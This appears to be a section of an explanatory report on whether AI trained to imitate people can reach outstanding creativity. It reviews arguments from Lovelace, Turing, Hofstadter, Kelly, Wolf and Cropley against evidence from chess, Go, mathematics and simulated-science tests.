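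Brooks expects the word "humanoid" to widen to include robots with bodies unlike ours. In a September 2025 essay, he forecasts that within fifteen years the robots their makers call humanoid will have wheels for feet and one to three arms. Many will have two-fingered grippers, and some will have suction cups. They may see with their own light source or at wavelengths invisible to people, and may have cameras in their hands and a camera near the crotch to watch the ground. Different models will do different specialized jobs.

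Parts of Brooks's forecast are already happening. He notes that wheeled humanoids have begun to appear, and the two-fingered gripper has been the usual robot hand since the 1960s. The German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties of gripper. He says nobody has made a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for industrial work. Forecasting that designs which already sell will keep selling is safer than forecasting a breakthrough, but Brooks also makes and sells wheeled robots.

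The forecast would be easier to check if it gave proportions. "Some may have suction cups" will be true if even one company uses them. A more specific forecast would be that fewer than half of the machines sold as humanoids in 2040 will have two legs and two hands with jointed fingers.

If Brooks is right, robot makers will have to give up some of the advantages they now claim for the human shape. Replacing legs with wheels would make videos of people only slightly less useful for training, because legs hardly matter in a video of someone washing up. Replacing fingers with a gripper would reduce their usefulness more, although Physical Intelligence's results suggest that much of what robots learn from people would still transfer. No human examples exist for a third arm or a camera in the palm, so companies would have to get that training data from simulation or from the robots themselves.

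## Does imitating people lead to outstanding creativity?

A second criticism of building humanlike machines is that a machine that thinks like people in general may be no more creative than they are, and very few people produce work that ranks with the best in its field. Language models seem especially open to this criticism because companies first train them to predict the next word of text people have written.

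Some evidence fits the view that imitating people limits a machine's creativity. PsyPost describes an analysis of 17 experiments, published between January 2022 and January 2025, in which generative AI did not outdo people at coming up with ideas. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not fit that view. Critics have given very different reasons for expecting a limit, and nearly all of them wrote before those proofs appeared.

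### Can a machine originate anything?

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace raised the oldest version of the objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She still suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in symbols.

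Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He doubted that people originate anything in her sense either, since their original work may develop from something a teacher taught them. He also said that machines often surprised him, because a person can know a program's rules without having worked out all their consequences. He proposed building a machine that learns as a child does, and he expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it.

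Language models are machines of that kind. Nobody at OpenAI knew how to disprove the unit distance conjecture, so nobody could have told a model which steps to carry out. If Lovelace's objection means that machines can do only what their makers already know how to do, it fails against such machines. This leaves open how far a machine that learns can go beyond what it was taught.

Turing had a suggestion about that too, based on nuclear reactors. In a small pile of uranium, each neutron sets off less than one more on average and the reaction dies out, while in a large enough pile it grows. He thought most human minds were "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put to them prompts less than one idea in reply, and that a small proportion were above the threshold. If each idea prompts *r* more on average, one idea leads to a total of

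1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

ideas when *r* is below 1. That is two ideas for *r* = 0.5, ten for 0.9 and a hundred for 0.99, and from 1 upwards there is no limit. If Turing's picture is roughly right, a machine only slightly more fertile than an ordinary person could be vastly more productive. But nobody has measured *r*, and the sum counts bad ideas along with good ones.

### Hofstadter and the Chopin mazurka

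In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program would eventually write beautiful music, but not soon. He thought it would have to "wander around the world on its own" and feel joy, loneliness and grief to compose as Chopin or Bach did, and that programs without such experience could produce only shallow forgeries.

A similar prediction in the same list was that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov 18 years later.

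In the mid-1990s Hofstadter came across EMI, David Cope's composing program. EMI cut a composer's scores into short fragments, recorded each one's role in the music, picked out patterns that recurred across several pieces, and assembled new works from the fragments. Hofstadter played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas on his piano and was alarmed that it seemed to express something. When he played EMI's music in lectures, many trained musicians thought the imitated composer had written it. He wrote in *Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye* (2001) that Chopin, music, or the human mind might be much shallower than he had believed.

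Hofstadter took a little comfort in EMI's lack of a style of its own. EMI's mazurka showed that a program with no life experience can write a convincing piece in Chopin's style, but EMI relied on the scores of a composer who had that experience. The chatbots that imitated famous authors in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had the same advantage. To refute Hofstadter's larger claim, a program would have to develop a new musical style that listeners came to value.

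His argument also applies better to some fields than to others. Readers of a novel about bereavement may care whether its author has lost anyone, but whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on its author's experiences.

### Kelly on changing the standard

In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Harvard philosopher Sean Kelly wrote that genius depends partly on the audience. He distinguished doing well by an existing standard from changing the standard, using the example of Arnold Schoenberg, who abandoned traditional harmony in the early twentieth century. Kelly considered Schoenberg a great innovator both because his music was new and because people could see in it a vision of how the world should be. In his view, a machine might happen to produce equally strange music, but it has no place in the community and no vision to offer it.

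Kelly allowed for one exception, which is that people may come to attribute genius to machines, as they have to lifeless totems. He thought this would show that people had denigrated themselves, not that machines had surpassed them. This makes his view very hard to test, because forecasters can check only whether a community accepts a machine's new standard, and Kelly would count that acceptance as a mistake.

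Professional Go players took up openings they had learned from AI programs, including early corner invasions that teachers used to discourage. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after AI programs surpassed the best human players. The professionals also made more moves that nobody had tried before.

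Kelly could answer that Go players accepted the new style because it wins games, whereas Schoenberg had no comparable way to prove he was right. That is a fair reply, but it limits the argument to fields without a clear measure of success, such as music and literature.

### Obedient students and revolutionaries

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions. When he began a doctorate, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything not already in a book. In his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf argues that AI companies are building machines with the same weakness, "very obedient students, not revolutionaries".

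Wolf thinks people are wrong to imagine Einstein as a good student scaled up. Copernicus had to contradict practically everything he had read about the heavens, and a model trained to agree with its sources is not rewarded for doing that. He thinks the tests companies use make matters worse, because even the hardest consist of questions with known answers.

Some of Wolf's examples are weaker than they look. Einstein did fail the entrance exam for the Zurich polytechnic, but he was 16, about two years younger than most candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Wolf also says that biologists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system for 25 years before anyone proposed using it to edit genes. They first noticed the DNA sequences in 1987 but did not demonstrate their role in immunity until 2007, five years before the famous proposal, so the delay was due more to missing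 facts than to a lack of daring.

Wolf wrote that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That is out of date, since the disproof of the unit distance conjecture used number theory to settle a question in geometry. The disproofs of that conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture also contradicted what most experts, and so most of the models' training text, had assumed. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the unit distance disproof a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions, but added that it still combined ideas from the existing literature, according to 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily.

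Doubting a conjecture takes less courage than doubting a theory, because everyone knows a conjecture may be false. So Wolf's demand for machines that find their own questions still holds. But he blames current incentives rather than machines as such, and he expects this to change if companies find a way to reward models for challenging what they have learned.

### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, who studies creativity at the University of South Australia, goes further and calculates a maximum. His paper *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* (2025) starts from the standard definition of creativity, which requires an idea to be both new and effective. He multiplies the two, so that an idea with none of either scores zero:

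creativity = novelty × effectiveness.

Effectiveness and novelty each run from 0 to 1. A language model chooses each word according to its probability, *p*, in the context. Cropley treats a likely word as effective, because it fits, and an unlikely one as novel. Effectiveness is then *p*, novelty is 1 − *p*, and creativity is their product, *p*(1 − *p*).

| Probability of the word | Effectiveness | Novelty | Creativity |
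|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

After "the cat sat on the", a model can write "mat", which fits but is stale, or something surprising that probably makes no sense. Because of this trade-off, the product of novelty and effectiveness can never exceed 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Cropley places 0.25 at the boundary between everyday and professional creativity. *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* (Dolan, 2025) presents this limit as a mathematical constraint on models such as ChatGPT. Cropley's university quotes him as saying that expert-level creativity would need "new architecture capable of generating ideas not tied to past statistical patterns" (UniSA, 2025).

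The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on assuming that novelty and effectiveness add up to 1. If they can vary separately, an idea with a novelty of 0.9 and an effectiveness of 0.8 scores 0.72. There are several reasons to reject the assumption.

Probability is a poor measure of effectiveness. The best word in a poem is often one that few readers would have predicted but nearly all recognise as right. The formula would also cap human writers, because if we estimated the probability of each word in *Hamlet* given the words before it, no word would score above 0.25. If Cropley judges Shakespeare's effectiveness another way, such as by asking critics, he can judge a machine's the same way.

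The score also depends on the unit of text. Suppose a model writes a sentence of 20 words, each with a probability of 50%. Every word gets the maximum score of 0.25. The probability of the whole sentence is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so it scores about 0.000001 as a single unit. The same sentence cannot be both as creative as possible and hardly creative at all. New ideas are usually expressed in familiar words. Most of the words in Einstein's papers, for example, were ordinary German.

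An experiment with short stories suggests that novelty and quality can rise together. Some people received five story ideas from an AI system, while others worked alone. Michigan Public (2024) reports that 600 evaluators rated the stories by people who received AI ideas as around 8% more novel and 9% more useful, where "useful" meant good enough to publish. People wrote all the stories, so the result does not measure what a model can do by itself.

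### Learning from weaker players

A model that only imitates people can outplay all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of chess games from the website Lichess. The training data did not include the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively.

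The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third was no better than the players in its training games. Lichess gives every new player a rating of 1500, so even the successful models played at a fairly ordinary standard.

The improvement came from lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choices less random. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while the other 60% are split evenly among six bad ones. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted. That is the best move here, because the players' mistakes are split among the other six.

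Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that exactly copies the move frequencies in its training data can never beat the best player in that data, because an average cannot exceed its highest member. They also found that lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points in the average position, but by more than five in some. The gain was concentrated in a few positions where weak players tend to blunder.

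Voting does not help when most players make the same mistake, because then the model makes it every time. This may be why the third model failed to improve. The stronger players' moves were less varied, so voting had fewer individual mistakes to remove. This limit is also a reason to doubt that voting leads to genius, since most experts would often have voted against an outstanding idea. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

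*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass its sources. The first, skill denoising, is the removal of errors. The other two may take it further. In skill selection, the model draws on whichever expert is strong in the relevant area. In skill generalization, it goes beyond what any of the experts could do, for example by combining facts that different people know. Skill generalization is close to Boden's combinational creativity.

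### Move 37

Trial and error can lead to ideas that no person has demonstrated. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone unusually far from the edge of the board. The stone later proved valuable, and AlphaGo won the game and the match.

AlphaGo's developers had first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players. Based on that training, it put the chance that a person would choose move 37 at about one in 10,000. But it had then played huge numbers of games against versions of itself to learn which positions tend to lead to a win, and during the match it also examined possible continuations. It could therefore estimate how well a move would work separately from how likely people were to play it. In Cropley's terms, move 37 had a novelty of 0.9999 without any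 loss of effectiveness.

People can do this too. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had given a similarly tiny chance of being played, and it won him his only game of the match.

Later systems relied less on people. AlphaGo Zero (2017) began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. In 2022 another DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, treated multiplying grids of numbers as a game that rewarded using fewer steps. For four-by-four grids of zeros and ones, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, it found a method that needed 47 multiplications. The previous best method, which dated from 1969, needed 49.

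Language models also learn by trial and error when companies reward them for correct answers, so the criticism that they just imitate people applies only to the first part of their training.

Wolf anticipated the example of move 37 and called it a straight-A answer to a question already contained in the rules of Go. He wrote that an Einstein of Go would invent a game as good as Go. Fortune (2025) reports that he repeated the comparison that June, likening the invention of a game to asking an original scientific question.

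In 2007 Ludi, a program written by the computer scientist Cameron Browne, invented board games by combining and altering the rules of existing ones, playing the results against itself, and scoring them on qualities that human players had been found to enjoy. One of its games, Yavalath, went on sale. A player wins by getting four pieces in a row but loses by getting three in a row first, so players mostly try to force each other into a losing move. Yavalath is clever and popular with enthusiasts, but nobody would rank it with Go. Browne also had to decide what makes a game good before the program could search for one.

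### Genius by volume

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has spent decades studying the careers of eminent people, and his account of genius is more encouraging for machines. In *Origins of Genius* (1999), he describes creativity as a Darwinian process in which people produce many variations without knowing which will succeed, and then keep the best. His "equal-odds rule" holds that the number of successes is, on average, a fixed share of the number of attempts:

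expected successes = success rate × attempts.

The most admired composers and scientists generally produced a lot of work, including a lot that was forgettable. If one work in 200 is outstanding, someone who completes 400 would average two outstanding works, and a machine with the same success rate that completes 400,000 would average 2,000. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 roughly fit this pattern, since the model fully solved only a small share of the problems it tried.

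The calculation requires the machine's success rate to be comparable to a person's. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of that person's publications, which supports Simonton. But they also found stable differences in scientists' ability to turn ideas into influential papers, so the number of papers only partly explains a scientist's success. If a machine's success rate at writing great novels is close to zero, even a million attempts may not produce one.

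The attempts also have to differ from one another. In the short-story experiment, stories that drew on AI ideas were more alike than those people wrote alone. A thousand drafts that are all variations on ten ideas are closer to ten attempts than a thousand. Trained experts learn to avoid unpromising variations, which raises their success rate but can also lead them all to miss the same good idea. A model trained on their work may likewise succeed more often but miss the same good ideas.

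### Rediscovering general relativity

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for the kind of creativity that Wolf finds missing. According to the Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, the test is to train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at the theory of general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that could do this would have artificial general intelligence.

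That is a very high bar for general intelligence, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed. It is a better bar for exceptional creativity. A pass would be impressive, but a failure would not show that a machine was less creative than people in general.

The cutoff date makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had his decisive thought in 1907, when he realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel any gravity. He published the principle that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable the same year, and by 1911 he had used it to predict that gravity bends light. All of this would be in the training data. The machine would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to those equations but rejected them because of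 a mistake, which delayed Einstein by two years. A modern system might well avoid that mistake. A cutoff of 1906 would test the harder conceptual step of connecting gravity with acceleration.

The examiners could give away the answer in other ways. If they ask the system to reconcile gravity with relativity, they have already told it which problem matters. In 1911 Newton's theory worked almost perfectly, and its best-known failure was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which some astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. The examiners also know what the right answer looks like, so if they pick the attempt that resembles Einstein's out of 10,000, they have done the work of recognizing the right theory for the system.

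It is also difficult to train such a system well. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They raise Hassabis's question but do not test it. Their account shows several practical obstacles:

- **Later facts slip in.** Old books carry modern introductions, and archives give some documents the wrong date. The model knows about the Second World War and the United Nations.
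- **Old text is hard to read.** With conventional scanning software, a model learns only 30% as efficiently as from text that people have transcribed. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.
- **Teaching it to converse requires a teacher.** Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade its answers, which inevitably passed on some modern habits.

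They estimate that all the old text they could collect would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A fair test with a 1911 cutoff would have even less text, so the model tested would be much weaker than the systems that solved the problems of 2026. Their collection is also almost entirely in English, while Einstein and most of the physicists he was answering wrote in German. If such a model failed, nobody could tell whether it lacked imagination or relevant training text.

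The closest attempt to run the test used an even earlier cutoff. 张 reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it observations that led to quantum theory and relativity, and even Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. When Hla described how light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once generated the suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea that won Einstein his Nobel Prize. But it didn't develop the idea, and it failed most of the time. Because Hla knew which answer to look for, one lucky phrase is weak evidence of creativity.

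### Tests without a cutoff

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues avoid using old text by turning known discoveries into puzzles without the field's own terminology, then testing whether a model can solve them. This lets them use current models, although a model may still recognise a famous idea despite the rewording.

In a 2025 study that 张 describes, Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned to predict the orbits well, but the law of gravity implied by its predictions was wrong, and wrong in a different way for each system. However, the model was a specialised predictor of orbits and had not learned to reason about physics in words or to design experiments.

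*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes Albert, a system in which several copies of a general model share the work of proposing theories, choosing experiments and running them. ARIA's staff invented five simulated worlds, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. Albert had between three and six instruments and up to 24 hours to investigate each world. Because the laws were new and ARIA kept them secret, they could not have been in any model's training data.

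GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world and all but one in a world of causes and effects. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every law in the causal world but only two in chemistry. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, genetics or physics. Scores had risen steeply over the previous six months. The scoring was generous, since ARIA counted the best of three runs and deducted nothing for false laws.

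These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can only repeat patterns from their training data. They are less relevant to Wolf's criticism, because ARIA had told Albert that there were laws to find and had provided the right instruments for finding them. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article, reports that real physics has not yet had a year like the one in mathematics. Physicists have to decide which small discrepancy is worth years of work, and none of these tests had the machine make that decision.
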